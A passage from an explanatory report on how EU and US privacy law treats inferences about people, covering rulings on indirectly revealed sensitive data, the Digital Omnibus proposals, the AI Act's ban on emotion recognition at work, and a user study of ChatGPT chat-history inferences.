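The first, *OT* (C-184/20), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The head of a publicly funded environmental organization refused to file a declaration of private interests, which had to name any spouse or partner. An ethics commission would have published part of the declaration online. A partner's name is not on the GDPR's list, but readers can usually deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The Court held in August 2022 that publishing data from which people could deduce sexual orientation counts as processing special category data, because a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection.

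*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) applied this approach to browsing. Germany's competition authority had ordered Facebook to stop linking users' accounts, without their consent, to data about their visits to other websites and apps. Some of those sites related to sensitive topics, as a gay dating site or a political party's site would. In July 2023, the Court held that collecting such visits and linking them to an account is special category processing if the data allow a sensitive trait to be revealed, even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. The Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

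Meta could not rely on the exception for data that people have obviously made public themselves. Visiting a website does not make the visit public, and clicking a "like" button makes the click public only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that show such clicks to everyone.

The third case, *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), is the closest to the shopper's. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued him for handling customers' health data without their explicit consent. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court that the orders revealed too little to be health data, since people also buy medicine for relatives or for future use. The Court disagreed in October 2024. It held that a customer's name, address and choice of medicine are health data because they link a person to a treatment, even if the medicine is only probably for that person.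 If it is for someone else, the order may reveal information about that person's health.

These rulings apply to both exposure and misattribution. A store can't escape the stricter rules by showing that its guess was wrong or that it was only a guess.

### When nobody draws the inference

Under the Meta ruling, data can be sensitive even if the company never draws the sensitive conclusion. For example, a website that records visits to a page about HIV treatment holds data from which a visitor's health could be inferred, even if its software has no field for health.

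It is less clear how broadly this applies. In all three cases, one fact pointed fairly directly to a sensitive trait: a partner's name, a visit to a particular kind of site or an order for a medicine. None of the cases involved weak clues that become revealing only in combination, such as the popular Facebook likes that predicted sexual orientation. The Court also did not say how probable an inference has to be.

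Regulators have taken a narrower view of weak clues. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, said in its guidelines on social media advertising that a platform does not process special category data merely by holding a lot of information that someone could use to infer a sensitive trait. But the platform must not draw the inference and must take measures to prevent it. The 2023 ruling may have made this advice out of date, since the Court gave no weight to the company's aims.

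The two approaches could treat the same behavior-only model differently. Suppose a store uses purchases of lotion and supplements only to predict when customers will run out. Under the Board's approach, the store could avoid the strict rules if it also prevented anyone from using the records to identify pregnant customers. Under a broad reading of the Court's approach, the purchases might be health data from the start, because someone could use them to identify pregnant customers.

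The question is harder still for language models, because researchers have read users' traits from a model's internal activity even when the model did not mention those traits. The Court's wording could cover a chatbot if an engineer can read a user's religion from its internal activity, but the Court has not ruled on such a case.

### The right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that inferences about a person, even when they count as personal data, get less protection in practice than a name or an address. They call inferences "economy class" personal data.

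Wachter and Mittelstadt drew part of their evidence from earlier rulings by the Court of Justice. In 2014, the Court held that applicants for Dutch residence permits had a right under data protection law to see the facts about them in an internal memo, but not the legal analysis. Nowak won access to his exam script, but the Court said that the right to correct personal data would not let him correct his answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that data protection law, as the Court read it, mainly governs the data that goes into an assessment and leaves the assessment's soundness to other laws.

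That is a serious gap for the shopper if the store labels her an "unreliable customer", especially if it refuses to explain the label because its method is a trade secret.

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right for high-risk inferences. These are conclusions that invade privacy or damage a person's reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain three things:

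1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

Afterward, the person could challenge an inference as unreasonable.

The proposed right would work quite well against a lender that labels the shopper a credit risk because she abandons baskets. The lender would have to say why shopping habits are a fair basis for a loan decision and show that people who abandon baskets repay less often. Showing that the prediction is accurate would not establish that its basis is fair, because a method can predict accurately from data that a lender should not use. The right would be less useful against the store's program that offers late-night visitors a more expensive skin cream set. The program makes no explicit inference about them, and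 a court might consider the offer too minor for the right to apply.

Later rulings have filled part of the gap. The three cases on indirect clues extended the extra protection to many inferences about sensitive traits. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave her a poor score. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR, rather than just preparation for the lender's decision, if the lender relies heavily on it.

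The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that this information is a trade secret, a court or regulator has to see it and weigh the two sides' interests.

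Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed that companies should have to justify an inference before using it, but none of these rulings requires that. The strongest rights also apply only when an automated decision has a legal or similarly serious effect. A label that only changes which advertisements the shopper sees will often have too little effect to qualify.

### What happened to "directly reveals"

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, considered reversing part of this development. On November 19, 2025, it published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a leaked draft of the package would have limited the extra protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait, such as a statement of someone's religion. Visits to a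 health clinic or a political website would have lost that protection.

The "directly reveals" limit did not enter the published proposal. The Commission's explanation of its changes, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), does not mention the limit but describes two new exceptions to the ban on using special category data. One lets a company verify someone's identity with biometric data that the person controls. The other concerns sensitive data that the company does not need but that remain in an AI system or its training data.

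To use the AI exception, a company must try to keep sensitive data out and must remove any it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the company must instead prevent the system from using the data to produce outputs or disclosing it to others. The exception doesn't cover companies that need sensitive data for their purpose. A store that set out to predict pregnancies couldn't use it, but a chatbot developer whose training data happened to include medical stories might be able to.

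The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that cannot realistically identify the person, even if another company could. This change could affect behavioral records more than either exception. Suppose the store replaces the shopper's name with a code and sends her clicks to an analytics firm that cannot look up the code. The clicks would remain personal data for the store, but the GDPR would generally not apply to the firm's use of them.

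The Commission based this on the September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, in which the Court accepted that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for some holders but not others. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil society groups, objects that the ruling depended on strict limits on who could access the data. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* warns that large behavioral logs could fall outside the GDPR in the very situations where companies combine and reuse them. People might also need access to the data to prove that they have a legal right of access.

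### Where the negotiations stand

Both the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament must agree to the change. The Council resisted the new definition of personal data early on. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop both the definition and the proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026) shows that Germany still wanted the GDPR's articles to reflect the *SRB* ruling. The compromise instead added an explanatory passage that calls for European Data Protection Board guidelines on when coded data stop being personal for some organizations.

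On October 21, 2026, EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards to the exceptions for AI training and biometric checks.

The same position would make it easier to use personal data for AI without consent, on the ground of legitimate interest. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems called this "a digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI*, a statement issued two days after the agreement. The group says companies could use almost all the personal data they hold. That seems too broad for sensitive data, because special category data require a separate exception as well as a legitimate interest. The concern is more serious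 for ordinary clicks and purchases, which a company could use to train a model to infer much else.

Parliament had not adopted a position by early December 2026. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's campaign site, *Data Privacy Ranking*. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because its largest group, the center-right European People's Party, is divided. Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until Parliament agrees on a position, so the current GDPR and the Court's three rulings still apply. Parliament could still propose a narrower category of sensitive data.

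### Access to hidden inferences

Another part of the Commission's proposal would affect whether people can find out what a company has inferred about them. They can currently ask for their data without giving a reason. Under the proposal, a company could refuse or charge for a request that it considers abusive, including one made for purposes other than data protection.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers asked for data on how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims by drivers against Uber and its competitor Ola and ordered the companies to disclose specified data and explain some of their automated decisions. Under the proposal,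 a company could argue that such drivers were really gathering evidence for an employment dispute.

In a related case, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in three of the deactivations. According to the study, Uber would have had a stronger case under the Commission's rules, because it could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts with drivers even if a person could have made the decision.

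A trade union institute has an interest in the outcome, and the study predicts how courts would apply rules that may never take effect. The study's point about evidence is still convincing, because a driver who does not know that Uber has labeled him a likely fraudster cannot challenge the label, even if he has strong legal rights.

### The case for a narrower category

Companies argue that the category of sensitive data has become too broad to be useful. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that companies help fund, makes this case. It recommends basing the extra protection on "actual use, intent, and risk of harm" instead of the presence of sensitive attributes. It argues that companies have limited resources for compliance and that the broad reading diverts those resources from the risks that matter most to people.

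The argument has some merit. A bookstore that sells a Bible, a cancer memoir and a gay romance might have to treat its whole order history as sensitive, even if it only wants to ship the books. Strict rules can also hinder efforts to reduce bias, which the think tank lists among its reasons for change. A bank needs some information about ethnicity to check whether its software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group.

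EDRi replies that weaker rules would reduce protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data, particularly in large systems that outsiders cannot inspect. A test based on intent is especially easy to evade. The store's two-offer program was not designed to find lonely people, but it could still learn to exploit them. Facebook could have said that it collected data on visits to other websites only to improve its advertising, and the Court rejected that kind of defense.

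Judging data by its use and risk is better than judging it by intent, but it leaves the records themselves less protected. A bookstore's order history may be harmless while the store uses it for deliveries but become dangerous if a hacker publishes it or a hostile government seizes it.

### California and Washington

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so people's rights depend largely on the state they live in. California's Consumer Privacy Act is unusually explicit about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business uses to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, "psychological trends", behavior, attitudes or abilities. A forecast of someone's behavior and a guess about their mind therefore both count as personal information if they are part of such a profile.

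California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, confirmed in a 2022 opinion that consumers can ask to see the inferences a business uses to profile them, even if the business generated those inferences itself or drew them from public records. The business does not have to reveal its algorithm. The right does not cover an inference that never goes into a profile. Bonta gave the example of a business that works out a customer's full postal code only to make a delivery.

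The right to delete is weaker because it covers information a business collected from the consumer, which arguably leaves out conclusions the business drew itself. The shopper might get a store to delete her clicks but not the label "price-sensitive" that it derived from them.

California also lets consumers tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive personal information, which includes health, religion, sexual orientation and precise location. This right does not apply if the business collects or uses the information without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the consumer. The right therefore depends on the business's purpose, whereas the EU Court of Justice disregards purpose.

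A 2024 amendment added neural data, which come from measuring nervous system activity, but excluded anything inferred from other kinds of data. A headset's reading of brain activity is sensitive under this rule even if nobody interprets it. A guess about mood based on typing rhythm is not neural data, although it might count as health information.

California's newer rules on automated decisions focus on what a system does. They apply when software replaces, or almost entirely replaces, human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. Businesses must notify consumers in advance, and consumers can ask how the system reached its result and, in many cases, opt out. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by January 1, 2027. The rules do not treat advertising as a significant decision, so they would cover a lender that rejects the shopper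 but not a store that steers her toward the $60 set.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most businesses since March 2024, deals with inferences about health in more detail. Its definition of health data includes information that a business derives from other data "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning" and uses to link a consumer to a health condition. A business needs consent to collect health data for anything beyond the product or service a consumer requested, and a signed authorization to sell it.

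Under the state attorney general's guidance, ordinary purchases are generally not health data, but a "pregnancy prediction score" based on them is, an example that closely resembles the Target story. Protection begins when the business processes the purchases to identify someone's health, so the law doesn't cover a list of lotion purchases that nobody analyzes.

The table applies these laws to four records that a store might keep about a customer.

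| Record | EU | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of lotion and supplements, never analyzed for health | Personal data; unclear whether sensitive | Personal information, probably not sensitive | Generally not health data |
| Pregnancy score | Sensitive, even if wrong | Personal information, probably sensitive | Health data |
| "Worried about money" | Personal data, usually not sensitive | Personal information if part of a profile | Usually not health data |
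| "Leaves when fees appear" | Personal data, usually not sensitive | Personal information if part of a profile | Not health data |

The last two rows are nearly identical, so replacing "worried about money" with a behavioral label would change little under any of these laws. The large differences are in the first two rows, which contain no claim about what the customer feels.

### Solove's dilemma

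In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that lawmakers have no good way to handle inferences when they protect sensitive data. If the law also protects data from which sensitive facts can be inferred, it covers almost all data, because software can infer health, religion or politics from what people buy, eat and watch. If the law ignores inferences, companies can get around the protection by inferring what they may not collect.

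A simple calculation shows why a list of sensitive data is hard to write. Suppose 2% of a store's customers are pregnant, and there are several products that pregnant customers are twice as likely to buy as others. If the purchases are otherwise unrelated, each one doubles the odds of pregnancy:

odds after n purchases = (2/98) × 2ⁿ

One such purchase raises the probability from 2% to only 4%, but five raise it to 40% and ten to 95%. The probability would rise more slowly in practice because real purchases are correlated. Still, no single product on the list is sensitive on its own, so a rule that protected only strong clues would miss the combination. Extending the rule to every clue would cover even everyday products such as soap.

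Solove also argues that inferences undermine consent. Target's customers did not know that their lotion purchases were revealing a pregnancy. A company can't easily warn people in a privacy notice about inferences it has not yet learned to make. This criticism applies fully to laws that rely on notice and choice. It applies less to the GDPR, where consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data, and companies must also limit how much data they use and for what purposes.

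Some of Solove's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that researchers correctly identified people's party from Facebook likes 85% of the time and their race 95% of the time, but those figures, from Kosinski and colleagues, are AUC scores, not accuracy rates. Lower accuracy does not remove the dilemma, because a wrong guess about someone's religion can also be dangerous, and the Court of Justice treats such a guess as sensitive data.

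### Rules on use and harm

Solove had already proposed an alternative in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). Legal rules would depend on how organizations use data and on the harm or risk that results, rather than on whether the data is classed as sensitive. Using soap purchases to reorder stock would raise few concerns, but an employer that used them to avoid hiring pregnant women would face strict rules.

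This approach suits behavior-only models because it does not depend on the names of a model's variables. If late-night visitors regretted their purchases much more often than other customers, a regulator could act without proving that the store's program infers who is lonely.

A use rule also has serious weaknesses as a replacement for rules on data. Harm often becomes visible only after a company has built its system, and the company holds most of the evidence. The Uber drivers needed access to data before they could show what the company had done. A use rule doesn't protect people whose records leak before anyone has misused them. Legislators also have to choose which uses count, and that choice can exclude a lot, as it did when California left out advertising.

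Ordinary limits on collection and storage can cover part of this gap, because they do not require anyone to decide which data are sensitive. In October 2024, the Court of Justice ruled on another case brought by Schrems, who had received advertisements aimed at gay people. It held that Meta could not use for advertising all the personal data it had gathered without restricting how long it used them or distinguishing between types of data. Such limits reduce the data available for any inference, including inferences nobody has thought of yet.

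Combining the two kinds of rule seems better than using either alone. Records closely linked to a sensitive trait, such as orders for medicine, would keep their extra protection whatever the company intended. Weak clues would get that protection once a company combined them into a score or used them to treat people differently, much as Washington does for health. Courts would still have to decide which links are close, but they would not have to classify every ordinary purchase, such as soap. This approach would also need rules against exploitation that apply even when no sensitive trait is involved, since the late-night shopper may be neither ill nor pregnant.

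## Where do emotion recognition rules draw the line?

EU privacy law protects a note that a shopper is "worried about money" about as much as a note that she "leaves when fees appear". The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, can treat two such statements very differently, depending on what the software infers, what data it uses and where it is used. For example, an employer may record that an employee is typing slowly, but risks a heavy fine if its software infers from this that she is frustrated.

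### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. A recital, an introductory note that helps courts interpret the Act, lists happiness, anger, shame and amusement among its examples. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18* shows. It also excludes the "mere detection" of obvious expressions and movements, such as a frown or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion.

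The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The GDPR's definition is similar but also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) point out that the AI Act has no such requirement.

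Suppose an employee's average gap between keystrokes rises from 200 to 250 milliseconds. Thousands of people type at that speed, so the figure alone can't identify her and is probably not biometric data under the GDPR. It could be biometric data under the AI Act, because it measures how she moves.

This wider reading is open to challenge. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that another recital calls for the Act's concept of biometric data to be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. If the EU Court of Justice applied the GDPR's condition that the data can identify a person, the Act would still cover most uses of faces and voices, but perhaps not simple measures such as typing speed.

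The Commission's guidelines count concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that she is smiling. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge applies this to job interviews, where software could report that a candidate is smiling but not that the candidate is happy. The guidelines also treat the way someone types as biometric data, but not the text she writes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

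### The ban at work and in education

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. A company that violates the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

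The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include home offices and virtual workspaces. The ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, but not customers. A call center may therefore use voice analysis to track callers' anger, but not its employees' anger. Someone can choose to learn a language at home with an app that recognizes emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it.

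The guidelines interpret both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve a certified medical device, and an employer can't rely on the medical exception to look for burnout or depression among its staff. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer could monitor the stress of a worker who operates dangerous machinery if stress created a specific danger, but could not use the results to judge the worker's performance.

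The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results are not shared with human resources staff and do not affect the working relationship. Technology's Legal Edge points out that this exemption appears nowhere in the Act. It could also be hard to apply. If a program coaches sales staff on how enthusiastic they sound and the company ranks them on a monthly leaderboard, the company may struggle to prove that the program did not influence anyone's pay or promotion.

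### Rules outside work and education

Emotion recognition is generally legal elsewhere, but two sets of duties apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, delaying the high-risk duties by 16 months but leaving the date of the ban unchanged.

| Rule | Where it applies | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Work and education | February 2, 2025 |
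| Duty to inform people | Permitted emotion recognition | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Permitted emotion recognition | December 2, 2027 |

Organizations that use emotion recognition must tell people about it no later than when they are first exposed to it, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) gives the date this duty starts. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives examples such as a wearable device that infers mood and a game that captures a player's expressions.

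The high-risk duties include assessing and reducing risks, checking accuracy and providing for human oversight. The amended Act exempts systems already on the market when these duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A mood-detecting product launched in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

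On May 19, 2026, the Commission also published draft guidance on which systems are high-risk, and it accepted comments until June 23, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a smartwatch that monitors mood as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. An AI companion that only reads and writes text would not automatically be high-risk, but one that infers feelings from a user's voice or video could be.

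The draft adds "click patterns" to the examples of behavioral biometrics. This probably means the rhythm of someone's clicks, since the draft describes behavioral biometrics as measuring movement and motor skills. On that reading, precise measurements of how a shopper moved and clicked the mouse might be biometric data, but a store's record that she clicked "checkout" would not be.

### One employee, five outputs

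Suppose an employer's software detects that an office worker is typing more slowly than usual. It could report this as "slower than usual", "tired", "frustrated" or "likely to resign". Later, it reports "frustrated" based only on the wording of one of her messages. The table shows how the Act probably classifies each output.

| Output | Evidence | Probable classification | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
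| "Slower than usual" | Typing speed | Not emotion recognition | Another program may use it to infer a mood |
| "Tired" | Typing speed | Not emotion recognition | It may really mean boredom or burnout |
| "Frustrated" | Typing speed | Banned | The Court may require data that can identify her |
| "Likely to resign" | Typing speed | Unclear | The ban may not cover intentions, and this may be only a forecast |
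| "Frustrated" | Wording of a message | Not covered by the ban | The software may also use her typing |

"Slower than usual" describes the worker's typing relative to her past typing, not her feelings. The recital excludes obvious movements, but that exclusion might not cover a 50-millisecond change, which nobody could see. The employer doesn't need the exclusion, though, if the software infers no emotion or intention.

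The answer would change if the employer fed the figure into a second program that labeled her frustrated. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems treats linked components as one system, so that companies can't avoid the rules by splitting a product in two. If a manager concludes from the figure that she is frustrated, the ban probably does not apply, because it covers only inferences by AI systems.

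**"Tired"** is probably allowed because the recital excludes fatigue. Its example is software that monitors pilots or drivers to prevent accidents, but the exclusion does not seem limited to such jobs. However, under the guidelines, employers may not measure boredom or look for burnout. Slow typing could come from fatigue, boredom, burnout or a bad night's sleep, and a vague label such as "low energy" could cover all of them.

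Wolters Kluwer's article notes that stress is also hard to classify because it has both physical and mental symptoms. The guidelines seem to treat it as an emotional state, since they forbid general monitoring of stress at work.

Inferring from typing that a worker is "frustrated" is the clearest violation. The guidelines count keystrokes as biometric data, and an ordinary office job offers no medical or safety reason for the inference. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems explicitly calls frustration an emotion. The recital's list of emotions doesn't include it, but that list only gives examples.

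**"Likely to resign"** is the hardest to classify. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission says the ban should cover both. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch data protection authority agrees, but considers the question unsettled. Its own example is software that uses an employee's facial expressions in meetings to detect her intention to resign.

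Even if the ban covers intentions, this output may not describe an intention. The software might have learned that 30 of every 100 workers whose typing slows down resign within six months. It could then give this worker a 30% chance of resigning even if she has never thought about leaving. A court could treat that figure as a forecast of an event, which would put it outside the definition of emotion recognition.

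Inferring from a message that someone is frustrated is outside the ban because written text is not biometric data. The Commission's draft treats stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, the same way. Both the draft and the 2025 guidelines use the example of software that judges the tone of an article, which is less intrusive than reading employees' messages. But the 2025 guidelines also state generally that the ban does not cover systems that infer emotions without biometric data.

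If the program combined the worker's wording with her typing rhythm, the ban would probably apply. If she dictated the message, her tone of voice would be biometric data, but it is less clear whether the transcript would count as ordinary text.

The employer would have other legal duties even where the ban doesn't apply. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyze the emotions of employees and customers in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority did this without explicitly classifying the voice data as biometric. The AI Act also has a high-risk category for systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so from December 2027 even "slower than usual" could trigger high-risk duties if the employer uses it to assess her performance.

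### Reasons to draw the line at biometric data

A rule based on the type of data is fairly easy to check. A developer usually knows whether a product analyzes faces, voices or typing rhythms, and so can tell before launch whether the rule allows its sale to employers. A ban on inferring emotions from any data would reach much further, and could cover an email program that warns an employee that her reply sounds angry or a translation program designed to preserve the tone of a letter.

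The ban also targets a method with a weak scientific basis. The Act's recitals list limited reliability, specificity and generalizability as shortcomings of emotion recognition. Barrett and colleagues used the same three criteria, along with a fourth, to judge facial expressions. Inferring "frustrated" from slow typing is open to this criticism, because researchers have found only weak and inconsistent links between typing and mood. The ban can therefore protect the worker from a label that is likely to be wrong.

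People can also control what they write more easily than how they type. The worker can leave a complaint out of a message, but she may not know that her typing has slowed down. This is a good reason to give bodily signals extra protection, but not to exclude her messages from the rules.

### Where the line misses the harm

A message can reveal much more about someone's feelings than her typing speed. "I can't take another month of these shifts" shows an employer that the worker is unhappy and why, whereas a delay of 50 milliseconds may only mean that she is eating. The Act bans the inference from typing but allows the one from the message. This makes some sense if the aim is to prevent misattribution, because the inference from typing is more likely to be wrong. It makes less sense if the aim is to prevent exposure, because the accurate inference is then the more harmful one.

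The Act's other reason for the ban is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which is the same whichever method the employer uses. A worker who depends on her salary can't easily object to software that analyzes her messages either. This objection would remain even if better science one day made emotion recognition reliable.

The Act similarly bans systems that use biometric data to deduce a person's sexual orientation, religion or political opinions. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that infers sexual orientation from photos on a social media platform to choose advertisements. According to the guidelines, the ban does not cover categorization based on social media activity. Kosinski and colleagues found that Facebook likes predicted sexual orientation quite well, but a company that made this inference from likes would be subject to privacy law rather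 than this ban.

Companies may also avoid the ban by relabeling what their products detect. The guidelines address the simplest case, saying that detecting an "angry attitude" is still emotion recognition. Wolters Kluwer's article warns of a subtler case, in which a developer claims that a product only detects smiles when it actually infers how workers feel. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, raised the same concern with the Dutch authority.

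Workers can face the same pressure to seem cheerful even when the labels are accurate. For example, the guidelines allow a broadcaster to use software to count how often its news presenters smile at the camera.

Systems that never output an emotion are even harder to classify. For example, a network trained to predict resignations might develop an internal variable that rises when workers are frustrated. The Act defines emotion recognition by a system's purpose, and the draft on high-risk systems relies on the purpose the provider intended. A variable that nobody intended or named would therefore probably not make the network an emotion recognition system, even if an engineer could use it to infer workers' moods. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as meeting transcription software.

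The Act's protection is weaker outside work and education. An online store may infer a customer's mood from her keystrokes and use it to choose advertisements, as long as it tells her and meets the other rules. The Act separately bans manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities, but only when a system distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban on exploitation covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

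These rules probably wouldn't cover the program that shows late-night visitors a $60 skin cream set. The program infers no emotion, being lonely or tired at midnight is not on the list of vulnerabilities, and one unwanted purchase would rarely count as significant harm.

### Cognitive biometric data

Some laws give special protection to neural data, but a company can infer some of the same mental states from eye movements or heart rate, which such laws may not cover. In *Beyond Neural Data* (2024), Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany therefore propose protecting "cognitive biometric data", meaning any bodily or behavioral data used to infer mental states such as thoughts, emotions and intentions.

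This approach would treat the office worker's data differently than the AI Act does. Her typing speed would need protection once the software used it to infer frustration or an intention to resign, and so would a shopper's. "Tired" would probably count as a mental state if it referred to mental fatigue, but "slower than usual" would not, because it doesn't describe her mind. Her messages would be covered only if "behavioral data" includes what people write. If it doesn't, the proposal would leave the same gap for text as the AI Act.

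A law would also have to specify whether it protects only data that a company uses to infer mental states or all data that someone could use to do so. Under the narrower rule, a company could collect years of keystrokes without extra protection and start inferring moods from them later. The broader rule could include almost every record of human behavior, the problem Solove describes for sensitive data in general.

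### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Farahany co-chaired the expert group that prepared the first draft. The recommendation is mainly about devices that measure or influence the brain and nervous system, but it also addresses threats to mental privacy from other data that can reveal mental states. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and advises against non-therapeutic uses for children and young people.

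The recommendation warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. This is broader in one respect than the AI Act's ban, because an employer can monitor productivity without inferring an emotion. The warning would apply to a headset that reported only "concentration down 20%", even if a court decided that concentration is not an emotion. It is less clear whether it would apply to an ordinary office keyboard.

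The recommendation also has much less legal force. Governments don't have to follow it, and no company can be fined for ignoring it. A country could use it as a model for a law that covers mental-state inferences from bodily signals in shops and homes as well as offices, but such a law would still not cover the store's two-offer program.

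## What do users object to, and which controls answer them?

The EU's AI Act treats a record of someone's typing speed very differently from an emotion inferred from it. Users seem to care less about that distinction than about whether an inference is right, whether they expected it and who will use it. The most direct evidence comes from Monteiro and colleagues, who showed 18 ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories.

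### Behavioral and psychological inferences

The General User Model turns computer activity into statements about a person, and the researchers adapted it to work on chats. Their tool extracted facts from up to 100 of a participant's recent conversations and drew conclusions from those facts. It sorted the conclusions into six categories: identity, psychometric traits (such as personality and values), interests, behavioral patterns (such as routines and habits), relationships and goals.

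In each category, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the one it scored as most sensitive among the rest. The 18 participants rated their comfort with the system having made each of these 215 inferences on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.97, but 14 participants gave at least one inference a 1 or 2. The tool had produced 7,395 inferences, and the selection favored striking and sensitive ones, so the average might be different for the rest.

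Participants also rated their comfort with three uses of each inference. The AI platform could use it to improve future conversations, advertisers could use it to choose ads, and outside tools could use it when acting for the user, for example when drafting an email.

| Inferences | AI platform | Advertisers | Outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests (most welcome) | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
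| Relationships (least welcome) | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Participants' comfort with sharing did not differ consistently between behavioral patterns and psychometric traits. This suggests that people do not see inferences about their behavior as clearly safer than inferences about their minds. But the evidence is weak, because each participant rated only about two inferences per category and ratings within a category varied widely, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The behavioral patterns were also readable conclusions about someone's habits, not raw logs or unnamed scores such as the store's "segment 14".

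Who received the inferences mattered more to participants than what the inferences were about. Participants were slightly more comfortable with the platform using inferences about their relationships (3.11) than with advertisers using inferences about their interests (2.89). Several said they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return. One feared that advertisers who knew about a person's problems could use "dark patterns", designs that trick people into choices. But each recipient was paired with a different purpose, so the ratings cannot show whether participants objected to advertisers having the inferences or to the inferences being used for advertising.

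People were more willing to let the platform use an inference if they thought it was useful for the system to have, but usefulness made no difference to their comfort with advertisers using it. Accuracy did not significantly predict comfort with any of the three recipients after the researchers controlled for the other ratings, so making inferences more accurate might not make people more willing to share them.

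### Wrong, unwelcome and surprising inferences

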